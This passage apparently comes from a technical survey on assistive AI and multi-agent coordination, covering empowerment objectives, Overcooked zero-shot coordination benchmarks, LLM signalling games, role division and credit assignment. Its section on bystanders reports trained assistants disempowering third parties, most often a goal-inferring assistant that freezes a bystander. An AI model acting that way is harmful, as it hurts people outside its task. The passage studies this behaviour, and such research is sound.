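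Myers and colleagues also proved that greater empowerment raises a lower bound on the average reward the person can expect. The proof assumes that the person's goals are spread evenly over all possible states, that the person can eventually reach every state and that the helper looks far enough ahead. An average over all possible goals guarantees little to someone with one particular goal. A couple who have a child will have fewer options for holidays, for example, but Myers and colleagues don't want an assistant to discourage couples from having children. The helper that blocked the corridor made a similar mistake, since it protected the leader's options by keeping the leader from its goal.

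### Stopping where the choices begin

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies empowerment to programming assistants, which often write a long block of code and get one important decision wrong. When the next few words of a program are easy to predict, typing them gives the programmer little influence over the result, so the assistant should write them and leave the next real decision to the programmer.

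To produce training examples, a language model estimates the probability of each successive token in existing programs. Each example ends just before the product of these probabilities drops below a threshold. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.05, the product is about 0.65 after three tokens and 0.03 after four. With a threshold of 1 in 16, the assistant learns to write the first three tokens and stop.

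Eighteen people tried this assistant and an untrained version of the same model, which could suggest at most 20 tokens at a time. Seventy-eight percent said they would enjoy using the trained assistant more. They accepted 8.1 percent of its suggestions and 6.2 percent of the untrained version's, and later deleted less of the text they had accepted from the trained one. The trained assistant also made fewer and shorter suggestions, so some people may have preferred it just because it interrupted them less. All the tasks were competitive programming problems, which differ from most everyday code.

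Predicting what a programmer will type uses much of the same evidence as guessing what they are trying to build, although this method doesn't identify a goal. The assistant acts while its prediction is fairly likely to be right and stops when it isn't, much like a helper that waits when p is close to one half.

### What happens to everyone else

Both approaches can harm people the helper is not trying to help. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that gives a manager more options by repeatedly reserving scarce meeting rooms, which leaves fewer options for everyone else.

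To measure this effect, they placed a user, a bystander and an assistant on a 5-by-5 grid with movable boxes. They counted the bystander as disempowered if it had less control over future states than it would with an assistant that acted at random. The table shows how often this happened in 100 layouts for each level of ability.

| What the assistant could do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to infer the user's goal |
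|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The objection that empowering one person can disempower another therefore applies at least as strongly to goal inference. The differences in the first two rows could be due to chance, but the other two are large. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze the bystander to remove that noise. The empowering assistant had less reason to do so, because its calculation of the user's options already assumed that the bystander would move at random.

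Some assistants harmed the bystander by doing nothing. In one layout, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, which the assistant didn't move because the user never had a goal there. In another, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode.

Yang and colleagues also tried adding the bystander's empowerment to the user's. This increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent of 106 layouts where the ordinary empowering assistant had disempowered the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. But it also significantly reduced the user's reward, so somebody has to decide how much weight each person gets, even when the assistant serves only one of them.

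*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes an objective based on a fair aggregate of power across many people and over time. The assistant doesn't need to know what any of them currently wants, but it needs a model of how they would behave under each possible goal. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the bystanders followed fixed policies, but real bystanders might complain, work around the assistant or get an assistant of their own.

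## Cooking with an unfamiliar partner in Overcooked

AssistanceZero had to work out what a person was building, but two cooks in a shared kitchen can agree on what to make and still get in each other's way because neither knows how the other works. Agents usually learn such tasks by self-play, in which an agent trains with copies of itself. This can produce agents that work well together but poorly with anyone else. To test for this, researchers use cross-play, in which they train several agents separately, pair them up, and compare each pair's score with the scores its members get with their own training partners. Working well with a new partner without practising together first is called zero-shot coordination.

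### The lever that pays less

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, use a game between two strangers to explain the difficulty. Each player chooses one of ten levers without knowing the other's choice. If both choose the same lever, the reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. If they choose different levers, they get nothing.

A pair that trains together learns to use one of the nine levers that give a reward of 1. These levers are identical, so chance in training determines which one the pair chooses. Two agents from different pairs therefore match only one time in nine, for an average reward of about 0.11. They would get 0.9 if both chose the odd lever, but self-play steers agents away from it because a pair that trains together can get 1 by settling on any of the others.

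Self-play looks for the pair of policies π¹ and π² with the highest expected return J(π¹, π²). Hu and colleagues proposed a different objective, which they call other-play:

maximize E[J(π¹, φ(π²))]

Here φ is a random relabelling of the game that leaves its rules and payoffs unchanged. In the lever game, φ shuffles the nine equal levers among themselves but can't move the tenth, because it pays a different amount, 0.9. Suppose an agent picks the tenth lever with probability q and otherwise always picks the same one of the nine. Its expected score under other-play is 0.9q² + (1 − q)²/9, which is highest when q is 1.

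The 0.9 lever is a good choice only if the partner reasons the same way. With a partner that picks one of the ten levers at random, it earns 0.09 on average, while each of the others earns 0.1. Hu and colleagues therefore define zero-shot coordination so that designers can agree in advance on a general training method, but not on what their agents will do in a particular game.

"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination tested its method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. The highest score is 25. Agents trained by self-play averaged 24.0 with their own partners but 2.5 with agents from other training runs, which had developed different conventions for hints. One agent hinted at a certain colour to tell its partner to discard its first card, while another took the same hint as an instruction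 to play its second card. Other-play, which shuffled the colours during training, raised the score with unfamiliar partners to 15.3 and barely changed the score with familiar ones. When an auxiliary loss also trained agents to predict whether a card was playable, the score with unfamiliar partners was 17.7 without other-play and 22.1 with it.

Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with the best other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.8 points with the other-play agent and 9.2 with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 21.0 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, so its score with unfamiliar but nearly identical agents was a poor predictor of its score with people.

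Other-play also requires designers to know which relabellings leave the game unchanged, and it doesn't remove every arbitrary choice. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) describes a game with two levers and two rounds, in which the players see each other's first choice. If they choose the same lever in the first round, they can both repeat that choice or both switch in the second. Either rule is optimal, and swapping the levers' labels doesn't favour either rule. Two agents trained separately by other-play can therefore choose the same lever in the first round and different levers in the second.

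### A kitchen for two

Most research on unfamiliar partners uses a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks move around a small grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, fetch a dish, fill it and carry it to a serving counter, which earns the team 20 points. At each step a cook can move in one of four directions, stay put, or interact with whatever is in front of it. The cooks can't stand on the same square.

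The benchmark has five standard kitchens. Cramped Room is tiny, and both cooks can reach everything. In Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination, a divider keeps the cooks in separate halves. Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit are loops around a central counter, where cooks who walk in opposite directions block each other. In these loops, a cook can carry every onion the long way round or leave it on the counter for its partner. Aroca-Ouellette, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2025) point out in *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* that passing onions across is faster but fails if the partner never picks them up. Carrying them is slower but works moderately well with any partner.

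Carroll and colleagues introduced the Overcooked benchmark in 2019 and found that agents trained by self-play did badly with people. They then trained a network to imitate recorded human games and used it as the practice partner for a reinforcement learner. Fictitious co-play, which Strouse and colleagues proposed in 2021, needs no human recordings. They trained a population of self-play agents from different random starts and kept three versions of each: untrained, about half trained and fully trained. A new agent then practised with all of them, so it met a range of habits and skill levels.

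Many later methods were attempts to build better populations of training partners. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, count more than 700 papers that use Overcooked to study zero-shot coordination, almost all of which vary the partners but not the kitchen.

### Clashing habits or unfamiliar situations?

Unfamiliar partners can fail for two reasons. Their conventions may clash, as in the lever game, or one may do something harmless that the other has never seen, such as leaving a plate on an unusual counter, and the other may not know how to continue. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) investigates which of these explains the failures in Overcooked.

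They illustrate the second kind with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button has its own pair of light bulbs and lights the odd-numbered one for one animal and the even-numbered one for the other. Bob sees which bulb is lit and guesses the animal. Any button gives Bob the answer, so the players don't need to agree on anything in advance. Pairs trained in self-play still failed with strangers, because each Bob had learned only about the bulbs his own Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random got perfect scores with everyone.

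For the kitchens, the researchers trained ten agents by ordinary self-play and ten by self-play with a wider range of starting positions. Ten times during training, they collected starting positions for later training games by having the agents in the second group play with one another and saving every tenth state. No agent trained with another, so the agents couldn't develop shared conventions by practising together.

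| Kitchen | Ordinary: own partner | Ordinary: strangers | Wider starts: own partner | Wider starts: strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Two kitchens had almost no gap to begin with. In the other three, scores with unfamiliar partners rose sharply, even though the agents had trained only with themselves. Gessler and colleagues conclude that the failures came mostly from agents encountering unfamiliar states, and that these kitchens are not a suitable test of zero-shot coordination.

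The evidence is strongest for Forced Coordination, where the gap shrank by 87 percent. It shrank by 58 percent in Counter Circuit and only 40 percent in Coordination Ring, so clashing habits may still matter in those two looped layouts. The agents also drew their starting positions from games with the same partners they later met in the test. This is reasonable for diagnosing why the agents failed, but a developer whose agent has to work with unknown partners would not have those games.

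Earlier methods that did well in these kitchens may therefore have succeeded by giving agents broader experience. Fictitious co-play does this as a side effect, because its half-trained partners drop things in odd places and stand in the way. This also helps agents work with people, who create situations that a self-play agent has never seen. But a high score in the old kitchens is weak evidence that an agent can recognise a partner's convention and adjust to it.

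A small gap in cross-play does not mean that an agent is robust, because agents trained separately by the same method can still behave much alike. Gessler and colleagues found that when people put plates on several counters in Cramped Room, the older agents would stand in a corner or repeatedly pick up and put down the same onion. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) likewise reports that agents trained with a multi-agent version of PPO led in Cramped Room with their original teammates but fell behind a rival method with unfamiliar ones.

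### Kitchens with a hidden recipe

OvercookedV2 adds several ingredients and recipes, limits how far each cook can see, and shows the current recipe only to a cook standing near a sign. If only one cook can see the sign, it has to let the other know what to make. Gessler and colleagues designed three kinds of kitchen around this problem.

In the first kind of kitchen, the informed cook can press a button that shows its partner the recipe, but the team loses points when it does. It can also signal without losing points, for example by leaving an ingredient on a certain counter, but a stranger won't know what the signal means. The second kind has no button. The cooks only learn whether each delivery was correct, so they must use that feedback to work out a code together. The third has neither a button nor feedback, but the informed cook can put the right ingredients in a pot and let its partner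 watch.

The table gives results for the simpler kitchen of each kind. The first column of scores shows self-play agents with their own partners, and the others show pairings with strangers. Scores can be negative because wrong deliveries lose points.

| Kitchen | Self-play, own partner | Self-play | Wider starts | Other-play | Fictitious co-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 154 | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 |
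| Feedback only | 145 | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 |
| Demonstration | 172 | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 |

Training from a wider range of starting positions had helped a lot in the old kitchens, but agents trained this way scored below zero in the first two kitchens, because knowing the room doesn't help an agent understand a new partner's signals. Self-play agents signalled by placing ingredients on the middle counter, and new partners who didn't know the code froze or kept serving the wrong dish. Fictitious co-play did best with new partners in those two kitchens, but it used a small population and scored poorly even with its own partner.

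A wider range of starting positions closed about 60 percent of the gap in the demonstration kitchen. Unfamiliar states therefore explain much of the failure there too, which makes this kitchen a less pure test.

### Changing the kitchen instead of the partner

If agents fail with new partners mainly because they meet unfamiliar situations, varying the partner during training is only one way to prevent this. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) kept self-play but changed the environment in every episode.

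The researchers began with a small grid on which two agents had to reach different green squares. On a fixed grid, self-play pairs learned fixed assignments, such as red going up and blue going down, and did badly with agents from other pairs. Agents trained by fictitious co-play learned to respond to what their partners did, but failed when the squares moved. Agents trained by self-play with randomly placed squares and starting points did well with unfamiliar partners. They scored 0.931 on the fixed grid, which the researchers had kept out of their training, while a partner that always responded perfectly would score 0.955. Agents without memory never achieved a positive score.

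Jha and colleagues wrote a program that can generate 1.16 × 10¹⁷ Overcooked kitchens. It takes the walls of one of the five standard kitchens, places pots, onions, plates and serving counters at random, and checks that the cooks can reach what they need. It also rotates some of the kitchens. The researchers excluded the five standard kitchens from training and trained every method for 3 billion steps.

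In cross-play on the five original kitchens, the agents trained on varied kitchens outscored agents trained in each of those kitchens, including ones trained by fictitious co-play. They also outscored agents trained with E3T, a leading method that makes the practice partner act partly at random and trains a network to predict its actions. Another 100 million training steps in the test kitchen raised the scores further but made the agents worse in other kitchens.

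The researchers then generated 100 more kitchens that no agent had seen. Agents trained by fictitious co-play and E3T scored 0 in all of them, while the agents trained on varied kitchens could still cook. The zeros are weak evidence about partner variety, because those agents had each known only one kitchen. According to the paper, they learn movements such as going to the third square from the left rather than the steps of making soup. The result on the five original kitchens is better evidence, because the rival agents had the advantage of knowing the room. Even so, the "new" kitchens in both tests have the same five wall arrangements as the training kitchens.

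Eighty people played in Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit with each kind of agent. They scored highest with E3T, which had trained in those kitchens. Their scores were nearly as high with the agents trained on varied kitchens, and clearly lower with fictitious co-play.

The agents ranked differently in people's ratings. Across seven questions, participants preferred the agents trained on varied kitchens and found them the most adaptable and least frustrating. They rated the version with extra practice in the test kitchen significantly higher than E3T. Agents trained on varied kitchens also collided with people least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that these agents had learned to get out of the way, which is pleasant for the other cook but can lower the score if that cook has a poor plan.

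These results fit the diagnosis in OvercookedV2. An agent that has cooked in millions of kitchens has seen onions and partners in all sorts of positions, so an unusual move by a stranger is less likely to confuse it. The success of training in varied kitchens on the old benchmark therefore doesn't show that it also prevents agents from forming private conventions.

### Changing both

Jha and colleagues tried to vary both partners and kitchens by running E3T on varied kitchens. The average cross-play score on the five original kitchens fell from 130.5 to 28.2. Random partners in changing kitchens apparently made training too noisy, and they suspected that the combination would need larger networks and longer training.

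In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported a combination of training methods that worked. They first trained several agents separately by self-play on varied kitchens. They then froze early, middle and late versions of six of these agents and trained a new agent with them as partners, again on varied kitchens. They also gave the new agent a prediction loss like the one in Goal Cycle, and cross-play scores were clearly lower without it.

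A foraging game shows that training with varied partners helps even when agents already train on varied grids. Two agents on a grid earn a reward only if they both go to the same one of two goals and stay there. Every method did well with familiar partners and familiar goal positions. Agents trained on fixed positions by self-play or fictitious co-play failed when the goals moved. Agents trained by self-play on varied positions coped with new positions, but their scores dropped with new partners. When both the positions and the partner were new, they scored about half as much as agents trained on both kinds of variety. Choosing a goal is much like choosing a lever, and practising on many grids hadn't taught separate pairs to choose the same way.

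Zhang and colleagues put their practice partners in identical situations in Coordination Ring, an Overcooked layout. Some tended to go clockwise and others anticlockwise, so an agent that trains with the whole group has to cope with both.

Zhang and colleagues had also kept the five original kitchens out of training. In cross-play on these kitchens, the combined method did significantly better on average than all the others they tested. The other methods included fictitious co-play, three more that trained in each kitchen separately with varied partners or rewards for identifying partners, and kitchen variety alone. On 100 more unseen kitchens, the methods trained in a single kitchen failed again, and the combined method beat kitchen variety alone.

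Seventy-three people then played one game with each of six kinds of agent, in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. They scored significantly higher with the combined method than with any of the others. They also rated it more adaptable and less frustrating, and said it got in their way less. Scores and ratings agreed this time, but the study did not include E3T, the method with which people had scored highest in the 2025 study.

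The agent seems to form an impression of its partner's skill. A simple classifier could predict from the agent's memory whether the partner was at an early, middle or late stage of training, and became more accurate as the game went on. The classifier couldn't do this from the memory of an agent trained only on varied kitchens. In one situation in Coordination Ring, the top pot needed one more onion and a nearer pot needed two. With a skilled partner, the agent put its onion in the nearer pot, apparently expecting its partner to add the next. With an unskilled one, it finished filling the top pot so that at least one soup would start cooking.

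### Which kind of variety matters more

The best way to vary training depends on why agents fail with unfamiliar partners. In the old kitchens, many failures come from unfamiliar states, so varying the kitchen helps more than varying the partner within one kitchen. When partners must make the same choice between two equally good options, as in the foraging game, an agent also needs to train with partners who choose differently from one another.

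More varied partners do not necessarily train a better agent, though. Zhang and colleagues measured how differently the members of each training population acted in the same situations, on a scale where 0 means they all act alike. Their population averaged 0.30 over the five kitchens, close to fictitious co-play's 0.31. A method designed to produce diverse partners reached 0.43, yet the agent it trained did worse. E3T's partly random partners were also unpredictable, but they had failed on varied kitchens. Practising with partners who are competent in different ways is probably more useful than practising with one who makes random moves.

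It is harder to tell how much of the improvement in Overcooked comes from partner variety. The combined method adds several partners to kitchen variety, but it also adds a prediction loss and far more total training, since each practice partner needed 3 billion steps of its own. A fairer comparison would give the agent with a single partner the same prediction loss and total training.

Another approach is to change the agent's structure instead of varying its training. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues divided their agent into a manager and a worker, as Kim and colleagues had done, but their manager chooses from a list of tasks that people would recognise, such as fetching a dish or putting an onion in the pot. The worker's reward doesn't depend on its partner, so it isn't rewarded for odd habits such as waiting until its partner faces a certain way. With the same practice partners, this design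 scored over 18 percent more with people than agents without it, and people preferred it. It also did more than ten times as well in altered kitchens.

Whatever the method, scores between artificial agents tend to overstate how well it works with people. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) tested 40 people in the five old kitchens and found that agents generally scored lower with people than with other agents. It attributed this to differences in the people's experience with the game.

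The newer methods have only partly answered the criticism in OvercookedV2. Unseen kitchens are a stricter test of whether an agent understands the task, and the foraging game requires partners to agree on an arbitrary choice. But in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the agents could see the whole kitchen, and every player knew that the order was onion soup. The researchers name kitchens with hidden information as a next step. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses OvercookedV2, but only the simpler demonstration kitchen, and leaves the other layouts to future work.

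### Agreeing on a signal during play

Adapting to a partner can mean recognising a type of player the agent already knows. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) tested this by changing the partner halfway through a game. A version of its agent that couldn't revise its initial guess about the partner's type scored noticeably lower in the second half. Adapting is harder in the feedback-only kitchens of OvercookedV2, where the cooks have to invent a shared code during the game.

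Language models can reason about a partner from a written description of the game, which might make them well suited to this. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested them on a game called Cat & Dog. Alice sees one of the two animals and can switch on a light that Bob sees, with no penalty. They gain 10 points if Bob then names the right animal and lose 10 if he names the wrong one. Alice can instead remove the wall between them for a penalty of 5 points, so that Bob sees the animal and they end up with 5 for certain.

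If Alice signals with the light and Bob interprets it correctly with probability p, they earn 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 on average. This is more than the 5 they would earn if Alice paid to remove the wall only when p exceeds 0.75. Two strangers have no reason to expect "on" to mean one animal rather than the other, so Alice should pay to remove the wall. Many models used the light anyway. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro described the choice as arbitrary and then used "on" for cat, while GPT-5.2 treated "on" as naturally meaning dog.

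More capable models were not reliably better. Claude Opus 5 never removed the wall when the researchers set it to reason briefly, but did so 74 percent of the time when it reasoned at length. GPT-5.6 Sol removed it at most 11 percent of the time, while Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model, almost always removed it.

Hayler and colleagues also had five models write programs that could play either role, and tested them on longer games inspired by OvercookedV2. The players repeat a similar game for ten rounds, with coloured levers in place of the animals and shapes in place of the light. If Bob guesses at random in the first round, he is equally likely to win or lose 10, but both players learn from the result what the signal meant. They can then earn 10 in each of the other nine rounds, for an average total of 90. Giving up some reward to reveal the answer in every round leaves a total of only 50.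 In a harder version, Alice presses a button without knowing which shape Bob will see, so she can't rely on the name of a shape to suggest its meaning.

| Game | Program with itself | With another program by the same model | With a program by a different model | Always revealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 9.8 | 2.4 | −0.5 | 5 |
| Ten rounds | 96.3 | 76.2 | 25.5 | 50 |
| Ten rounds, hidden shapes | 73.4 | 54.8 | 51.2 | 50 |

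Programs written by different models earned half as much in the ordinary ten-round game as they would have by always revealing the answer. They did better when the shapes were hidden, although the scores varied so much that the difference could be due to chance. Many programs assumed a code based on alphabetical order. Hiding the shapes prevents this and forces them to learn a code from the results, which may explain the higher scores. Models that chose each move as they played did well over ten rounds with a copy of themselves, with Grok 4.1 Fast averaging 95.8 and GPT-5.2 averaging 82.7. The researchers didn't pair different models this way over ten rounds, and they tried their newest models only on the one-round game.

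A short instruction to avoid any signal that could be replaced with an equally good one solved the one-round game, and all the developers could share it. In a test with four models, every pairing then earned exactly 5. But the same instruction stopped Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 from developing a code over ten rounds. Each now gave up points to reveal the answer every time and scored 50, well below what it had earned without the instruction. Hayler and colleagues prefer this excessive caution to confident misunderstanding, but regard avoiding both as an open problem.

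## Dividing roles within a team

Unlike agents that have to pick the same lever, agents that divide up work have to act differently from one another, which is harder if they are copies of each other. Developers often train a single policy and run a copy of it in every agent, because each copy's experience then improves all the others. Two cooks with the same policy and the same view of the kitchen may both go for the onions, leaving nobody to fetch a dish.

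### Why identical agents collide

Suppose two agents have to cover jobs A and B, and neither sees the other's choice. They share a policy and see the same things, so each takes job A with the same probability p. They cover both jobs if one takes A and the other takes B, which happens with probability

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

If the policy always picks the same job, p is 0 or 1 and the agents always collide. They do best when p is ½, and then they succeed half the time. More training can't improve on that, because the formula holds for every value of p. *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves this for the same problem, which researchers call the XOR game. It also proves that agents with separate policies can learn to succeed every time.

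Larger teams do worse. If four agents choose among four jobs at random, there are 4⁴ = 256 equally likely outcomes, and only 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 of them cover every job. That is about 9 percent. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, prove that no shared policy can do better. With N agents and K jobs, the highest possible chance that they all choose different jobs is

(1 − 1/K)(1 − 2/K) … (1 − (N − 1)/K)

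Spare jobs make collisions rarer, but the risk adds up over repeated choices. Two agents choosing among eight jobs can pick different ones 7/8 of the time. To finish all eight in four steps, they have to pick different jobs at every step as the list shrinks, and the chance of that is at most 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or about 0.27.

### Breaking the symmetry

Two agents that choose between two jobs by tossing coins need two attempts on average to cover both, and with memory they can then keep the jobs they have. If they follow the same fixed rules instead, both notice the collision, both switch, and they collide again. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen, 2026) cites the computer scientist Dana Angluin's 1980 proof that identical, anonymous processors cannot break symmetry without randomness.

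Patil and colleagues had each agent draw a random number at every step and broadcast it to its teammates. An agent ignores teammates with lower numbers and pays attention to those with higher ones, so the agent with the highest number acts independently and the others can adapt to it. These agents succeeded every time in the XOR game, while agents with deterministic shared policies succeeded about half the time. The ranking also mattered, since the win rate in a combat game was zero when ordinary random noise inside the network replaced it. However, agents trained on the XOR game as a pair with three options failed when they played as a trio.

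Agents can divide roles using their identities instead of random numbers if they share a rule for doing so. The language-model agents in *AutoScientists* (2026) form their own research teams and use alphabetical order to decide which of them consolidates the discussion. In *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), removing the agents' identifiers made all their policies symmetric, so the agents did not develop differences.

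Giving agents different role names may not help them divide a task if the names do not specify what each agent should do. Yuan and colleagues had two copies of a language model collect eight coloured balls within ten steps, without communicating. A ball counted only if exactly one agent chose it. With no randomness in the model's output, the pair never finished, even when one copy was called Leader and the other Follower, because neither name indicated which balls to take. More randomness led the agents to choose different balls on some steps, but it made them worse at another version of the game in which both had to choose the same ball.

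Asking each agent to predict its teammate's choice helped when they had to separate, but only about 30 percent of the predictions were right. The agents did much better when the prompt told them to work out whether each target needed one agent or both, then use their labels to decide who did what. They succeeded 99.6 percent of the time across games that required separating, meeting or a mixture of the two, compared with 71.1 percent for agents that predicted each other's choices. Without the instruction to work out how many agents each target needed, success in the mixed games fell to 18 percent. The agents needed no training, but Yuan and colleagues had given them the procedure in the prompt.

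### Who earned the reward?

Agents that can act differently still have to learn which division of work is best. This brings back the credit assignment problem, because they can't tell from a shared reward who contributed. Suppose eight delivery robots each succeed half the time, independently, and the team earns 1 per parcel. One robot's delivery adds 1 to the team's score, but the total from the other seven varies from round to round with a standard deviation of √(7 × 0.25), or about 1.3, so the one robot's success is hard to detect.

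Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, describe how some agents become lazy. Once one robot delivers well, a teammate that is still learning may mostly get in the way when it experiments nearby, so it learns to stand still. Du and colleagues add that partial observability makes credit harder to assign, because an agent can't see how its teammates affected the score.

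Sunehag and colleagues learned a separate value for each agent's action and trained the sum of these values to match the team's return. If the team scores whenever robot 1 delivers, whether or not robot 2 blocks the doorway, the sum fits best when delivering has a high value and blocking has none. This works only if contributions roughly add up, which they don't in the XOR game. There, Q₁(A) + Q₂(B) and Q₁(B) + Q₂(A) should both equal 1, while Q₁(A) + Q₂(A) and Q₁(B) + Q₂(B) should both equal 0. Both pairs of sums contain the same four values, but the first pair would have to total 2 and the second 0. Job A has no fixed value for an agent because its value depends on which job the other agent chooses.

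Another approach is to ask what would have happened if one agent had acted differently. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017) builds on an older idea, the difference reward:

Dᵢ = r(everyone's actions) − r(the same actions, with agent i's replaced by a default)

If robot 1 delivers a parcel while robot 2 blocks a doorway, the team scores 1. If robot 1 had waited, the team would have scored 0, so robot 1's difference reward is 1. If robot 2 had waited, the team would still have scored 1, so robot 2's difference reward is 0. The drawback is that calculating these rewards requires an extra simulation for each agent. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) applies a similar test to teams of language models by removing one agent and checking how the result changes.

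Assigning credit by comparing the team's results with and without each agent can undervalue backup. If two reviewers catch the same bug, removing either one changes nothing, so neither gets credit, even though the team would have missed the bug if both were absent. *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (2026) avoids this problem by giving agents local rewards, but somebody then has to design those rewards to serve the whole team.

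With enough data, a team may not need to work out each agent's credit. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained groups of up to nine agents that all ran the same language model. Everything the agents wrote in an attempt received the same credit, based on the group's total reward. Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3 to 51.8 percent. Each step compared 16 attempts at each of 200 or more tasks, which probably helped average out the effects of individual teammates.

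### ROMA and the roles of soldiers

In *ROMA*, an early attempt to have agents learn their own roles, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2020) wanted agents to share what they learned without all behaving the same way. They used battles from the video game StarCraft II in which each agent controls one unit and the whole team shares a reward.

At each step, a network called the role encoder takes what an agent's unit can see and produces a probability distribution. The agent draws its role, a set of three numbers, from this distribution. A second network turns the role into some of the weights of the agent's own decision network. All the agents share these two networks, but units in different situations tend to get different roles and so behave differently. A unit's role can also change during a battle.

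This structure doesn't guarantee useful roles, so Wang and colleagues added two terms to the training objective:

L = L_TD + λ_I L_I + λ_D L_D

L_TD is the usual error in predicting the team's return. ROMA predicts that return by combining the agents' individual values in a more flexible way than adding them up. The constants λ_I and λ_D weight the other two terms.

L_I makes roles recognisable from behaviour by rewarding high mutual information, I(ρᵢ; τᵢ | oᵢ), between an agent's role ρᵢ and its history of observations and actions τᵢ, given its current observation oᵢ. For example, if a network can infer from a unit's recent behaviour that the unit has been shielding others, the unit's role should reflect that. L_I also discourages roles from changing at every step.

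L_D makes agents specialise. For every pair, it requires either that their roles are similar or that their behaviour is different:

I(ρᵢ; τⱼ | oⱼ) + d(τᵢ, τⱼ) > U

Here d is a network that learns to measure how differently two agents behave, and U is a threshold. Training allows pairs of agents to differ, because simply making every role fit every agent's behaviour would give the whole team the same role. It is also designed to keep the number of differing pairs small, so that agents doing similar work can share a role.

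In one battle, seven Marines, two Marauders and a Medivac, which heals the others, faced a larger army. The team never won without the two extra terms. With them, the Medivac's role had become distinct by 6 million training steps, and the team had started to win. Marines and Marauders then developed different roles, and the team won more often. The Medivac's separate role was partly built into the game, since only the Medivac can heal.

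A battle between ten identical Marines and eleven enemy Marines is better evidence that the agents learned to divide the work themselves. At the start, their roles depended on position, which helped them form an arc around the enemy. Later, their roles depended mainly on health. The healthiest Marines moved forward to draw fire while injured ones shot from further back. Wang and colleagues found that the specialisation term contributed more to performance than the term for recognisable roles. ROMA did substantially better than the algorithms they compared it with, especially on maps with more than ten agents.

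The Marines had the same abilities, but they stood in different places and lost health at different rates, which broke the symmetry between them. Two agents with exactly the same view would draw their roles from the same distribution, so their roles could differ only by chance, as in the two-job problem.

### Learning how to hold a discussion

StarCraft units can divide a battle by position and health, but a team working on a hard mathematics problem may not know how to break it into parts until someone has nearly solved it. In *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together*, Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) therefore have teams of language models learn how to organise a discussion rather than how to split up a particular problem.

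The team learns a collection of up to ten written strategies, without changing any model's weights. Each strategy divides the discussion into phases and specifies who takes part in each, how many rounds it lasts, and whether everyone gets a summary afterwards. It also contains instructions for the whole team and sometimes a role for a particular member.

One team consisted of o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3, and learned from 15 problems in a 2024 mathematics competition. In its initial strategy, members solved a problem separately, discussed it for two rounds and voted. For each problem, o3-mini read the team's earlier discussions and results and proposed up to three revised strategies in each of six rounds. If a new strategy solved the problem, the team tried it on five others. Another copy of o3-mini rejected strategies that contained hints about a specific problem. The researchers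 then chose strategies that together solved as many training problems as possible, and froze them before testing.

A second team of Gemini-2.5-Flash, Llama-4-Maverick and GPT-4.1 learned from 25 graduate-level science questions. In one case, the group had dropped a member's well-supported claim while reaching agreement, so Gemini proposed a final auditor to compare the group's answer with the members' original attempts and restore anything wrongly dropped. With the new strategy, the team solved that question and all five of the others.

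For each new problem, the team uses every strategy to write a separate solution. One member then checks the solutions for errors and selects an answer. The table shows average scores, in percent, on five mathematics and physics benchmarks and on three benchmarks of knowledge and logic.

| Method | Mathematics and physics | Knowledge and logic |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest member alone | 48.8 | 65.9 |
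| Starting strategy, run once | 54.1 | 69.6 |
| Three copies of one model, learned strategies | 56.0 | 70.9 |
| One model playing every part, with about the same compute as the team | 58.7 | 72.1 |
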